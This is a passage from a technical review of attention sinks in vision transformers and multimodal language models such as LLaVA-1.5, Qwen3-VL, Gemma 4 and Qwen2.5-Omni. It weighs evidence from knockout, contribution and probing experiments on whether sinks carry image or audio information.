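Researchers found sinks in visual encoders before they studied them in multimodal models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) reported that some patches in uninformative background areas develop hidden states of unusually large norm, or length, and hold information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues added registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the picture. The registers take over the role of the high-norm patches and leave cleaner features for the real patches, which helps with tasks such as segmentation and object detection. *Vision Transformers Don't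 Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) later argued that an encoder can have registers without being trained with them. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises Darcet and colleagues' work and what followed.

Sinks sit at the start of the text in a language model but on scattered patches in an encoder. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) attributes this mainly to the different kinds of attention the two use. In a language model, all later tokens can attend to the first one, whereas in an encoder every patch can usually attend to every other patch, so the encoder's architecture gives no position an advantage.

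Training can still tie an encoder's sinks to fixed positions. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, a study of five families of vision models, found that the sinks of DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, are always the same four patches in the top left corner. These sinks follow the learned position vectors. Swapping the vectors of the corner and the centre reduced attention to the corner from 80 times to 1.7 times what a patch would get if attention were spread evenly, and raised attention to the centre from 1 to 80 times. SigLIP, an encoder common in multimodal models, also has four fixed sinks, in the bottom left corner.

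The same study tested whether the large norms cause the attention. In DINOv2, attention starts to gather on the four patches from the first layer, but only at layer 8 (counting from zero) does a feed-forward network multiply their norms by 52. At layer 9, swapping the directions of keys between sinks and other patches transferred 99% of the attention, while swapping their lengths changed it by less than 2%. This test is better controlled than the key edits in multimodal models, and its result for direction agrees with theirs.

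*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* examines a version of CLIP in which the main sink is the class token, an extra token that summarises the image. In the middle layers, several patches receive more attention than the class token, but which patches do so depends on the image, and their norms stay ordinary. LLaVA-1.5 uses a larger CLIP as its encoder, and Choi and colleagues find patches with very large values in it. Findings about one size of an encoder therefore may not hold for another size.

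### Two origins in LLaVA-1.5

All of these sinks attract attention inside the encoder, but they affect a map of the language model's attention only if text tokens attend to them too. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that text tokens do, at least in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The higher a token's norm in the encoder, the more attention it tends to receive when the language model writes its answer.

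Choi and colleagues divide visual sinks by origin. Encoder-born sinks already have a massive activation when they leave the encoder, while language-model-born sinks acquire one only inside the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 576 image tokens, they counted an average of 2.6 encoder-born sinks per image and about seven language-model-born sinks, which appear at layer 2 and remain until the last layer.

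An encoder-born sink leaves the encoder with a single spike, in dimension 650. The projector then mixes all the dimensions, so the token enters the language model with a long vector but no spike. A language-model-born sink gets its massive activation from the early feed-forward networks, in the same two dimensions as the text sink. Luo and colleagues found that, near the end of the language model, encoder-born sinks have large values in three other dimensions, 982, 2494 and 3263.

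Each layer of the language model normalises the hidden states before it computes keys, so vector length alone can't explain why the model would attend to sinks that come from the vision encoder. If these sinks attract attention, it must be because of the direction of their vectors. The three recurring dimensions suggest that the sinks share a direction, but none of these studies tested this by editing the sinks' keys.

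Over 1,000 questions, Luo and colleagues measured average attention of 1.27% for each language-model-born sink, 1.13% for each encoder-born sink and 0.15% for each ordinary image token. With about seven, four and 565 tokens in the three groups, the total is close to 100%, so these appear to be shares of the attention to the image. If that attention were spread evenly over all 576 image tokens, each would receive 0.17%, so both kinds of sink receive about seven times the even share on average.

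Most of them would probably fall short of the 100 times that Zhang and colleagues require, although an average can hide a few layers with much stronger sinks. The disagreement about where visual sinks come from may arise partly because the papers study different tokens. Zhang and colleagues explain the few tokens that dominate a map, while Luo and colleagues include tokens that are only moderately bright.

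Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, disagree with Luo and colleagues more directly. They studied the same LLaVA-1.5-7B and report that the language model "largely disregards" encoder-born sinks. However, their cut-off was a norm of 75 in the encoder's last layer, where Luo and colleagues used 100, so they may have included weaker tokens as sinks. Choi and colleagues agree with Luo and colleagues. They select encoder-born sinks by their value in dimension 650 and find that these receive clearly more attention per token than ordinary tokens.

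### How the encoder and the language model can both be involved

Some evidence suggests that the two components work together. Fan and colleagues found that language-model-born sinks are nearly the same across images before the language model processes them, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The second feed-forward network then turns them sharply towards the beginning-of-text marker. When the researchers skipped this network, the alignment did not form.

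Choi and colleagues saw something similar in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which combines SigLIP with Qwen2. Its language-model-born sinks already have raised values when they leave the encoder, though in dimensions other than the one that identifies encoder-born sinks. By layer 4, the language model has produced massive activations in the same dimension for both groups. The division by origin is therefore less sharp in this model than in LLaVA-1.5.

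In one plausible sequence, the encoder and projector produce a few tokens with almost the same vector for every image. An early feed-forward network responds to that vector much as it responds to the first token of a text, and adds a massive activation to it. Later layers then compute a key close to the text sink's. If so, the encoder would supply the vectors, and the language model would determine whether they become sinks. InternVL3-8B would have almost no visual sinks because Qwen2.5 doesn't respond this way to the vectors its encoder supplies, and InternVL3.5-8B would have them because Qwen3 does.

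Nobody has traced this sequence in the InternVL models, and it can't be the only way visual sinks form, because Gemma 4's have no massive activations. A direct test would pair the same language model with an encoder that has registers and with one that doesn't, and train both systems on the same data. If the encoder only supplies candidates, registers should make visual sinks fewer or move them, but a language model that doesn't respond to such vectors should have few sinks with either encoder. The account also predicts few visual sinks in models whose gated attention has removed the text sink. None of these studies has checked this prediction.

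### Rotary position encoding

*What Drives Attention Sinks?* (Xiaofeng Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes visual sinks to the way rotary position encoding weakens attention over distance. Most current language models use this encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens.

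*ASAP* (2026) explains how such a decay could affect a map. Models often flatten an image row by row into one long sequence, with the question after it. In LLaVA-1.5, the top left token is then 575 positions further from the question than the bottom right token, so it should receive less attention even if it is just as relevant. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) gives a mathematical bound for a query and a key that are $t$ positions apart:

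$$|q^\top R_t\,k| \le C\,\bigl(|S_1| + |S_2| + \dots + |S_{d/2}|\bigr), \qquad S_j = e^{it\theta_1} + \dots + e^{it\theta_j}.$$

Here $R_t$ is the rotation for that distance, $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key, and $C$ depends on the query and the key. Each pair of dimensions rotates at its own speed, $\theta_1$ for the first pair, $\theta_2$ for the second and so on. At a large distance the terms in each $S_j$ point in many different directions and partly cancel, which lowers the bound. The paper concludes that attention to the image must fade as an answer grows longer and gets further from the image.

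The bound does not establish this conclusion, because it only limits how far a score can be from zero. Scores for ordinary tokens are often negative, and a negative score rises as it shrinks towards zero. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) adds that the decay from rotary encoding is gradual, and that over many layers the causal mask counteracts it by favouring early tokens. Deeper models become more biased towards the beginning of the sequence, which is the opposite of what the decay alone would produce.

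Even if the decay is real, it explains visual sinks poorly. It changes slowly with position, whereas a sink can receive hundreds of times as much attention as its immediate neighbour. The decay also doesn't explain why only one of the InternVL models has strong sinks, since both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 use rotary encoding. It could explain a general brightening towards the bottom of a map, so readers should be cautious about interpreting one.

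Rotary encoding may have more to do with the text sink. Ruscio (2025) points out that the first token receives no rotation, which makes it easy for every query to attend to. *What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio et al., 2025) also reports that the type of position encoding influences the pattern of sinks. But Gu and colleagues found sinks in a text model without any position encoding, so the missing rotation can't be necessary for a sink to form and at most helps determine which token becomes one.

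### Gemma 4 and the text it cannot reach

Gemma 4's strong visual sinks have another cause, the sliding window in most of its layers. At the model's highest image setting, a V\* photograph takes up about 1,080 tokens, which puts the text before the image outside the question tokens' window in those layers. The attention weights still have to sum to one, so the attention that would have gone to that text goes elsewhere, much of it to a few image tokens.

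Zhang and colleagues tested this by reducing the image to 261 tokens, so that the whole prompt fit inside the window. The table gives averages over the sliding-window layers for 100 V\* images, before and after the reduction. The first three columns of figures are shares of the question's total attention.

| Model | Text before the image | Image | Strongest image token | Strongest token's share of the image attention |
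|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% → 38% | 55% → 19% | 21% → 7% | 37% → 35% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0% → 37% | 51% → 16% | 16% → 3% | 30% → 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% → 49% | 60% → 14% | 10% → 3% | 17% → 19% |

Once the text was within reach, much of the attention moved from the image to the text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image tokens stand in for a text sink that is out of reach. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the results support, because the attention spread over the text before the image, and little of it went to the token that serves as the text sink in the full-attention layers. Reducing the image also made it coarser as well as bringing the text within reach, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would keep the image at full size and put neutral text between it and the question.

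The full-attention layers lack strong visual sinks, which fits the explanation because the question tokens can attend to the text sink there. But that text sink is weak, receiving 10% to 22% of the question's attention, compared with 49% to 77% in the other models.

Using a smaller image doesn't necessarily improve an attention map from the sliding-window layers. In Gemma-4-E2B, a smaller image reduced attention to the strongest image token by two thirds, but it reduced attention to the rest of the image by nearly as large a proportion. A map of each token's share of the image attention would therefore show that token almost as bright as before.

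## Testing whether attended tokens carry information

Someone attributing an answer to parts of an image can ignore a visual sink's bright spot in the attention map if the sink passes no information about the image to the text tokens. But the sink may hold a summary of the scene, and ignoring it would then leave out part of the explanation. Attention weights alone can't show which is the case, so researchers have measured the size of the vector that sinks add to other tokens, and have blocked attention to sinks to see whether the output changes. They disagree about the result, partly because they have tested different tokens.

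### Weight times value

The attention contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ in one head is the length of the vector that $j$ actually adds:

$$c_{i,j} = \lVert \alpha_{i,j}\,W_O v_j\rVert = \alpha_{i,j}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert ,$$

where $v_j$ is the token's value and $W_O$ is the transformation the head applies before adding its result to the hidden state. The idea goes back to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), who worked on text models.

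Suppose a sink has an attention weight of 0.60 and a transformed value of length 0.05, while a token on a street sign has a weight of 0.02 and a transformed value of length 4. The sink contributes 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the sign token contributes 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. The sink is thirty times as bright as the sign token on the attention map but contributes less than half as much to the output.

A contribution has a direction as well as a length, but the formula measures only the length. Two contributions of length 0.08 in opposite directions cancel out. For the same reason, we can't simply add up the lengths for 500 ordinary tokens and compare the total with that of four sinks.

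A large contribution also isn't necessarily informative. If a token adds the same vector for every image and question, it may be essential to the computation without carrying any information about the input. A small contribution may still determine which of two answers the model gives if it points in the right direction. The measure is most useful for showing that a token can't have had much direct effect in a given head and layer.

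### Blocking attention to a token

Attention knockout tests what happens without the connection. The experimenter chooses which tokens should stop attending to which others (the blocked edges) and in which layers, then runs the model again. Kang and colleagues, who take the procedure from Geva and colleagues (2023), set the scores of the blocked edges to minus infinity before the softmax. If $B$ is the set of tokens that token $i$ may no longer attend to, the new weights are

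$$\alpha'_{i,j} = 0 \;\text{ for } j \in B, \qquad \alpha'_{i,k} = \frac{\alpha_{i,k}}{1-\sum_{j\in B}\alpha_{i,j}} \;\text{ for } k \notin B .$$

The remaining tokens therefore share out the attention that the blocked ones held. If the text sink has 60% of the attention and a visual sink has 20%, blocking the visual sink raises the text sink to 75%. (Setting weights to zero after the softmax, as Gupta and colleagues did, leaves the other weights alone and makes the head's output smaller or larger depending on what was removed.)

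Experimenters usually block attention across a window of layers, such as layers 9 to 16, and move that window through the model. Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because the text tokens can get the same information one layer later. A wide window blocks more of these later routes, but it disturbs the model more and makes it harder to tell when the information moved.

To measure the effect, one can compare the probability $p$ of the original answer before and after:

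$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p}{p} .$$

A fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.60 is a relative change of −25%, and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is −50%. The second change looks larger, but the answer was already unlikely, so the starting probability should be reported too.

Counting correct answers is simpler but can miss changes in the model's output. If the probability of an answer drops from 0.90 to 0.55, the model still gives that answer and the count stays the same. Newly right answers can also offset newly wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues edited the keys of some image tokens in Gemma-4-12B, accuracy on the 8K version of HR-Bench rose from 54% to 57%, but only 77% of the answers stayed the same.

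Any knockout also needs a control that blocks an equal number of randomly chosen tokens in the same layers. Without one, the effect of losing particular information can't be distinguished from the general damage of interfering with attention. The match is imperfect because eight sinks may hold half of the attention to the image, and eight random tokens about 1% of it. If blocking the sinks does no harm, they were dispensable, but any harm may come from the larger disturbance to attention rather than from lost information.

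A knockout that has no effect shows that the model could answer without the blocked connection, but the connection may still have carried information. Suppose that a visual sink and the tokens on a street sign both carry the word on the sign, and either is enough for the answer. Blocking either one alone changes nothing, even though the model used both. Only blocking them together would reveal the dependence.

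### Kang and colleagues' masking experiment

The best-known evidence that visual sinks carry little information comes from an experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kang and colleagues selected the image tokens with large values in the text sink's dimensions and blocked the text tokens' attention to them. They then tested the model on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. In half the questions, the object is absent. Blocking the sinks made little difference to performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly.

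They also compared attention contributions on the same model and benchmark. On average, a visual sink contributed much less to a text token than image tokens in general did. Together, the two results are good evidence that these sinks gave text tokens little of the information the model needed to answer questions about objects.

The drop in the control is oddly large, though. The control drew new random tokens at each layer. With eight blocked tokens per layer (the number Kang and colleagues use as an example), 32 layers and 576 image tokens, it would block an ordinary token in only 8 × 32 / 576 = 0.44 layers on average, so the text could still attend to that token in almost all layers. Lost information therefore seems unlikely to explain a large drop, and the result is worth replicating with the same random tokens blocked in every layer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the blocked tokens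 differ between layers, and that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

The blocking was also incomplete, although Kang and colleagues write that it stops the model from receiving any information from the sinks. They blocked only the edges from sinks to text, so image tokens later in the sequence could still attend to a sink and pass on what they received. Text tokens could also attend to the sinks freely before layer 3, because the criterion can't select the sinks until they have acquired their massive activations in layer 2.

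The criterion probably misses sinks that come from the visual encoder, which matters most for the dispute. Those sinks enter the language model as long vectors without the spikes that Kang and colleagues look for. Choi and colleagues therefore treat the masking result as evidence about sinks that form in the language model.

### How much sinks add in newer models

Zhang and colleagues measured contributions in their seven models with sinks, at the layer where visual sinks receive the most attention. In every head, they divided the length of the visual sinks' combined contribution by the length of the head's whole output, and did the same for the text sink. They also compared the direction of the output with and without the visual sinks.

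| Model | Visual sinks' share of image attention | Visual sinks' contribution / output | Text sink's contribution / output | Cosine of output with and without visual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
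| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the four full-attention models, visual sinks receive 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but contribute only 3% to 16% of the output's length. The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated, because the first figure is a share of the attention to the image and the second is relative to the whole output. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink receives 74% of the question's attention. If it receives about as much at the layer in the table, at most 26% is left for everything else, and the visual sinks receive at most 0.70 × 26%, or 18%, of the total. Their contribution of 11% doesn't look especially small compared with 18%.

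The cosines don't add much either. Removing a vector 0.11 times as long as the output turns the output by at most about 6 degrees, so the cosine has to be at least about 0.994.

The value vectors are better evidence. In these four models, a visual sink's value vector is very short and close in direction to the text sink's, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with a median of −0.1 for image tokens. A visual sink therefore adds little, and what it adds mostly repeats what the text sink already supplies. Because these vectors are so similar across tokens, they have little room for details of a particular photograph.

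The text sink's own figures show why contribution should not be mistaken for information. In the four full-attention models the text sink is the first token of the sequence, so its value is the same for every image and question. It still supplies 38% to 66% of the output's length. A small value doesn't prevent this when a head gives that token most of its attention, and when the values of the other tokens partly cancel. (Dividing by the head's own output also makes a nearly inactive head count as much as an active one.)

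Zhang and colleagues also tried discarding the sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B. They ranked the image tokens by attention at layer 20 and kept only the top half or the top quarter from that layer on. The sinks stay when the ranking uses the original attention map, but drop out at the one-quarter setting when it uses a map from which sinks have been removed. The model gave identical answers to the V\* questions in all settings, with 73% correct.

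This seems to confirm that the sinks are dispensable, but so were thousands of other image tokens in the same test. Keeping only a quarter of the roughly 3,300 image tokens in a V\* photograph removes nearly 2,500 of them without changing any answers, so the test provides little evidence about the four sinks in particular. By layer 20 the text tokens may already have collected most of what they needed, or the kept quarter may have been sufficient.

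### Gemma 4 depends on its image sinks

Gemma 4 shows the opposite pattern in the same table. The contribution of its visual sinks is at least as long as the head's output. The ratio of the two lengths can exceed 1 because other contributions partly cancel that of the sinks. For example, if the sinks add 1.2 in one direction and the rest add 0.2 in the opposite direction, the output has length 1. Removing the sinks would greatly change the output's direction, by almost 90 degrees in Gemma-4-E2B.

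The image sinks occur in Gemma 4's sliding-window layers, where the text sink falls outside the window and contributes nothing. The image sinks' values are of ordinary size, so the attention they receive has its full effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses its image sinks, and changing the sinks' keys alters its output.

It is unclear whether the sinks supply details of the picture or a fairly constant vector that these layers need in place of the text sink's. In either case, the sinks would make a large contribution and disturbing them would do damage. One could distinguish the two cases by replacing a sink's value with the value from the corresponding token in an unrelated photograph. If the answers stayed the same, the layers would need the sink but not its content, much as in the text model where Xiao and colleagues replaced the first tokens with line breaks.

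### Sinks that describe the scene

The argument that sinks carry information starts with the visual encoder, where Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm patches hold information about the whole image. Luo and colleagues traced such tokens into LLaVA-1.5. According to Choi and colleagues, Luo and colleagues used modified attention masks to isolate the visual tokens and translated them into words from the model's vocabulary. They found that the sinks from the encoder hold global information and can be enough on their own for some tasks about the whole scene.

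That result is compatible with finding that blocking the sinks does no harm, because keeping only the sinks tests whether they are sufficient, not whether they are necessary. A photograph of a beach could be recognisable from three sink tokens alone, and equally recognisable from the other 573 tokens.

Choi and colleagues looked for scene information with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a hidden state. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with coloured geometric objects, and probed for four properties:

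- the number of objects
- the size of the largest object, in five classes
- which of eight colours were present
- which of three shapes were present

At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probes received the pooled hidden states of the encoder-born sinks, of the language-model-born sinks, or of five randomly chosen ordinary tokens. They were more accurate on both kinds of sink than on the ordinary tokens for all four properties, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The gap was largest for the number of objects, which a single patch is unlikely to show. For colours and shapes, accuracy on the ordinary tokens gradually caught up in deeper layers. Accuracy on the sinks stayed level or rose with depth, so the language model doesn't erase this information.

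The comparison is more informative about individual tokens than about the image as a whole. Five random patches are about 1% of the 576, and in a CLEVR scene many of them would show only grey background. Sinks evidently hold more information about the scene than a few random patches do, but the ordinary tokens together may hold all of that information and more. If so, blocking the sinks would not hurt performance even though the probes succeed.

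The probes also read a token's hidden state, whereas attention passes on its value. The value is computed after normalisation, which shrinks everything in the hidden state except the massive activation. A linear probe can still find a pattern that has become very small, because it can learn to scale it back up, but the model's value transformation is fixed and may pass on almost none of it. So a language-model-born sink could encode the number of objects and still add nearly the same vector to the text whatever that number is. No one has tested this directly in LLaVA-1.5, but it would explain how Kang and colleagues and Choi and colleagues could both be right about the same tokens.

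### The trade-off between the whole scene and fine detail

Choi and colleagues point out that a model may not use everything a probe can find, so they tested the effect of changing how much attention the sinks receive. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they multiplied the keys of the encoder-born sinks by one coefficient and the keys of all other image tokens by another, one layer at a time. They tried eleven pairs of coefficients, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and reported the best result in each block of four layers.

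On the MMStar benchmark, the effect depended on the category of question. Accuracy on fine-grained perception rose by 2.1 to 6.5 points. On coarse perception, which concerns the whole image, even the best setting lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.3 points. On logical reasoning, the best setting added 7.1 points in layers 4 to 7, but in layers 28 to 31 every setting did worse than the original model. Choi and colleagues conclude that sinks help a model judge the scene as a whole and can crowd out the evidence it needs for details.

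This is a reasonable reading, but the experiment has two weaknesses. The gains come from the best of eleven settings and four layers, chosen on the same questions used to measure the gains, so chance accounts for some of the improvement. Also, because the two coefficients always add up to one, no setting leaves the image keys unchanged. Setting both to 0.5, for example, halves every image token's score without favouring either group. The losses on coarse perception may come from this general weakening rather than from a changed balance between the groups.

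A smaller coefficient also doesn't always mean less attention, because ordinary tokens often have negative scores. Halving a score of −4 gives −2, which multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The coefficients therefore don't measure how much attention each group received.

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small network to set the two coefficients from the last token's hidden state, rather than choosing the best setting for each task. They left the rest of the model unchanged. At layer 10, the best single layer, the network raised accuracy by 0.7 points on MMStar and by 2.1 points on CVBench, a test of counting, depth, distance and spatial relations. For counting questions, it set the coefficient for encoder-born sinks to only about 0.05.

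Yet in the probing experiment, sinks had their largest lead on the number of objects. CLEVR scenes are much simpler than photographs, which may explain some of the mismatch. The mismatch is still a good reason not to assume that the model relies on information just because a probe can recover it.

### Heads that attend mostly to a sink

If a sink carries no information, removing a head that gives it most of the attention should do little harm to the model's performance. Yoo and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-Omni by removing one head at a time and running AVHBench. Here the sink is usually the text sink, not an image or video token.

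| Head | Attention to the sink | Overall change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 76% | +1.4% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 66% | +1.1% |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 70% | +0.7% |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 75% | −1.8% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 88% | −2.7% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 78% | −3.9% |

A high share of attention to the sink evidently doesn't make a head redundant. Yoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the sink's value encodes something useful, but that doesn't follow, because removing a head also removes the effect of the remaining 12% to 34% of its attention. A head that is idle on most inputs may also be important on a few, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the table shows selected cases from a model with hundreds of heads.

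A narrower test in LLaVA-1.5-7B had a different result. Kang and colleagues blocked attention to the image only in certain heads and left those heads otherwise intact. Performance on POPE fell further when they did this in image-centric heads than in random ones. It stayed fairly stable when they did it in the remaining heads, which include those whose image attention goes largely to sinks. This experiment is more relevant to reading an attention map, because the reader wants to know whether the head took information from the image.

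Yoo and colleagues offer another explanation of what the text sink does. They split a head's output into two sums,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{i,j}v_j + \sum_{j \notin S}\alpha_{i,j}v_j ,$$

where $S$ is the set of sink tokens. As most tokens attend strongly to the same sink, the first sum is a shared bias added to nearly all of them. Turning the other tokens' head outputs towards the sink's value improved AVHBench scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points. These gains are small, but they fit the idea that the direction of the vector matters to the model. A shared bias of this kind can be useful without saying anything about a particular video.

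### Giving the first token something to carry

The first token attends only to itself, so it can't contain anything about the image or the question. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets it attend to all the image and text tokens at a single layer while the model processes the prompt. Every other token keeps its usual restrictions, and the model then writes its answer normally. Later tokens already attend strongly to the first position, so they now receive a summary of the prompt from it.

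The method raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 points in four multimodal models, compared with prompting the same models to reason step by step. These averages have standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.5 points, so the gain in any one model is modest, though all four improved. On POPE alone, the method made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and slightly lowered accuracy in Gemma-3-12B.

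The experiment shows that a sink's position can carry information that later layers can use, but not that sinks normally do this. The method assumes that the first token doesn't normally carry such information, and Zhu and colleagues report that the token becomes less dominant as a sink once it depends on the input. Image tokens differ from the first token because the encoder has usually mixed information from the whole picture into them before the language model receives them.

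### Different tokens, different questions

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are compared by what they tested.

| Work | Model | Tokens tested | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image tokens with large values in the text sink's dimensions | Whether an object is present |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten recent models | Image tokens with at least 100 times the uniform share | Small objects in large photographs |
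| Luo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image tokens with long vectors in the encoder | Whole-scene and local questions |
| Choi and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Encoder-born and language-model-born sinks | Scene properties, perception and reasoning |
| Yoo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | Mostly the text sink | Video with sound |

Differences between models clearly matter in one case. Zhang and colleagues used the same method on Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, and found that image sinks have values of ordinary size in Gemma 4 but not in Qwen3-VL. However, three of the five studies used LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the choice of model can't explain why those three disagree.

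The definition of a sink explains more of the disagreement. The tokens that seem empty in LLaVA-1.5 are mainly sinks that arise in the language model, while the strongest claims of useful scene information concern sinks that arise in the encoder. But the probes found scene information in both. On present evidence, it is safer to conclude that sinks arising in the language model pass on little information needed for the text than that they contain none.

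The choice of task may hide information that sinks still carry. A question about a small object in a large photograph depends on a few patches, and a summary of the scene would hardly help answer it. An unchanged score on V\* is therefore poor evidence that sinks carry no summary. POPE is a little better, since a summary that identifies a kitchen would help predict whether the picture contains a toaster, but the right answer usually depends on the object itself.

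No study in the table blocked both kinds of sink in the same model and compared the effect on answer probability between whole-scene and detailed questions. Such a test would also need to stop later image tokens from attending to the sinks, because information could otherwise reach the answer through those tokens, as it could in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Until then, readers have good grounds to discount the visual sinks in a Qwen3-VL attention map when the question is about a small object. But in LLaVA-1.5, the sinks that arise in the vision encoder may contribute to the answer to a question such as "Where was this photograph taken?", even if their patches show only sky.

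## Attributing an answer to sound or picture: a disputed case

Someone who asks a model about a video may want to know whether the answer came from the picture or the soundtrack. Two studies from 2026 examined how Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-3B combines sound and picture, and they disagree about its deep layers. One concludes that information from both enters the text mainly in those layers, and that the picture overrides the sound. The other concludes that neither reaches the answer in the last few layers, where attention to the video goes mostly to sinks. Both studies number the model's 36 layers from 0 to 35.

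### Captions for videos with the wrong soundtrack

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) studied captioning by prompting models to "describe what you see and hear" in 500 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human descriptions of the sounds. Half of the clips kept their own soundtrack, and the other half got one from an unrelated clip, so a bird on a wire might appear with a man talking over running water. The swap matters because a model can often guess a sound from the picture, in which case a correct caption is weak evidence that it used the sound.

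A second language model scored each caption from 0 to 1 for how well it described the sounds and, separately, the picture. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (rank correlations of 0.82 for sound and 0.73 for the picture). Qwen2.5-Omni's captions scored 60% for sound on clips with their own soundtrack and 23% on clips with the wrong one.

Audio tokens received 40% to 50% of the attention from the caption's words in layers 0 to 5 and almost none in later layers. Attention to video tokens rose through the middle of the model and reached 20% to 40% in layers 15 to 30. At nearly every depth, most of the attention went to the prompt text.

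The early attention to sound also appears outside captioning. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, Park, Li and Qiu (2026) gave the same model 40 passages, each once as speech and once as an image of the printed page, with the same question both times. At layer 2, the speech received 2.1 times as much attention as the page.

Judging by these totals alone, the model seems to take in the sound early and then write its caption from the picture. Other experiments by Selvakumar and colleagues partly contradict this reading.

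### Blocking sound or video while the model writes

Selvakumar and colleagues asked the model to describe only what it saw or only what it heard. They used attention knockout in windows of nine consecutive layers to stop the caption's words from attending to either the audio or the video tokens. The two 50% changes in the table are relative to the score without blocking.

| Soundtrack | Description requested | Audio blocked | Video blocked |
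|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Picture | No clear change | About 10% worse, starting around layer 15 |
| Matching | Sound | About 10% worse | About 10% worse |
| Mismatched | Picture | No change | Worse from around layer 15, by about 40% in the final layers |
| Mismatched | Sound | Worse from the middle layers, by up to 50% in the final layers | Better, by about 50% in the final layers |

When the soundtrack matched the picture, blocking either source did little harm, because the model could infer much of the missing information from the other. With mismatched clips, blocking the audio in the final layers lowered the model's score for sound by up to half, even though audio tokens receive almost no attention in those layers.

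The near-zero total is therefore a poor guide to the influence of the sound. One likely reason is that the total is an average over all the words of a caption. Suppose two words in a 50-word caption name sounds, and each places 20% of its attention on the audio in some layer, while the other 48 place none there. The average is 0.8%, which looks close to zero on a plot, but the two words that name sounds may still depend on the audio.

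Blocking the video, by contrast, improved the descriptions of sound. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the picture interferes with the sound in the deep layers. An increase in attention to the audio probably doesn't explain the improvement. If the video holds 30% of the attention, blocking it multiplies every other token's share by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which would raise the audio's share from 1% to only 1.4%. General damage from the method doesn't explain the results either, since blocking the audio left descriptions of the picture intact.

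It is less clear whether the model recovers sounds it had missed. The scoring penalises invented sounds, and a model that can't attend to a helicopter on screen is less likely to report its noise. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reporting fewer invented sounds rather than more real ones. Separate scores for invented and correctly reported sounds would show how much.

Two other models showed the same pattern, with differences. In VideoLLaMA 2.1, blocking the video on mismatched clips removed almost all ability to describe the picture and greatly improved the descriptions of sound. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, the improvement was smaller and occurred even when the soundtrack matched. Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that this model may transfer information over more layers than a nine-layer window covers.

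### Information about sound that the captions leave out

Selvakumar and colleagues also tested whether the audio tokens contain information that does not reach the caption. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into scores for words, as though it came from the last layer. The audio tokens yielded words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. On the mismatched clips, the decoded words covered 61.4% of the sounds in the human descriptions, compared with the captions' score of 23%.

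The gap between 61.4% and 23% is probably overstated. The 61.4% is the share of true sounds that appear anywhere among the decoded words, while the 23% also includes a penalty for false ones. A list decoded from hundreds of tokens also has many chances to include the right word. The qualitative finding is more secure, because correct sounds appeared among the decoded words even when the caption omitted them.

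The meaningful words appeared mainly in the last five layers, but this doesn't show that the model uses the audio there. The logit lens decodes hidden states as if they came from the last layer, so it tends to work best near the end of the model.

To find out where the preference for pictures came from, Selvakumar and colleagues compared the model with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that takes no sound. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the same video and the first model's caption up to each word, and had it predict the next word. For words that described sounds, its top prediction matched the first model's word 66% of the time, and that word was among its top three predictions 85% of the time. They suggest that training on mostly visual data produced the preference. But the caption so far may contain information from the sound. After "a baby", a model without audio can easily predict "crying", so the test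 overstates how much of the caption comes from the picture.

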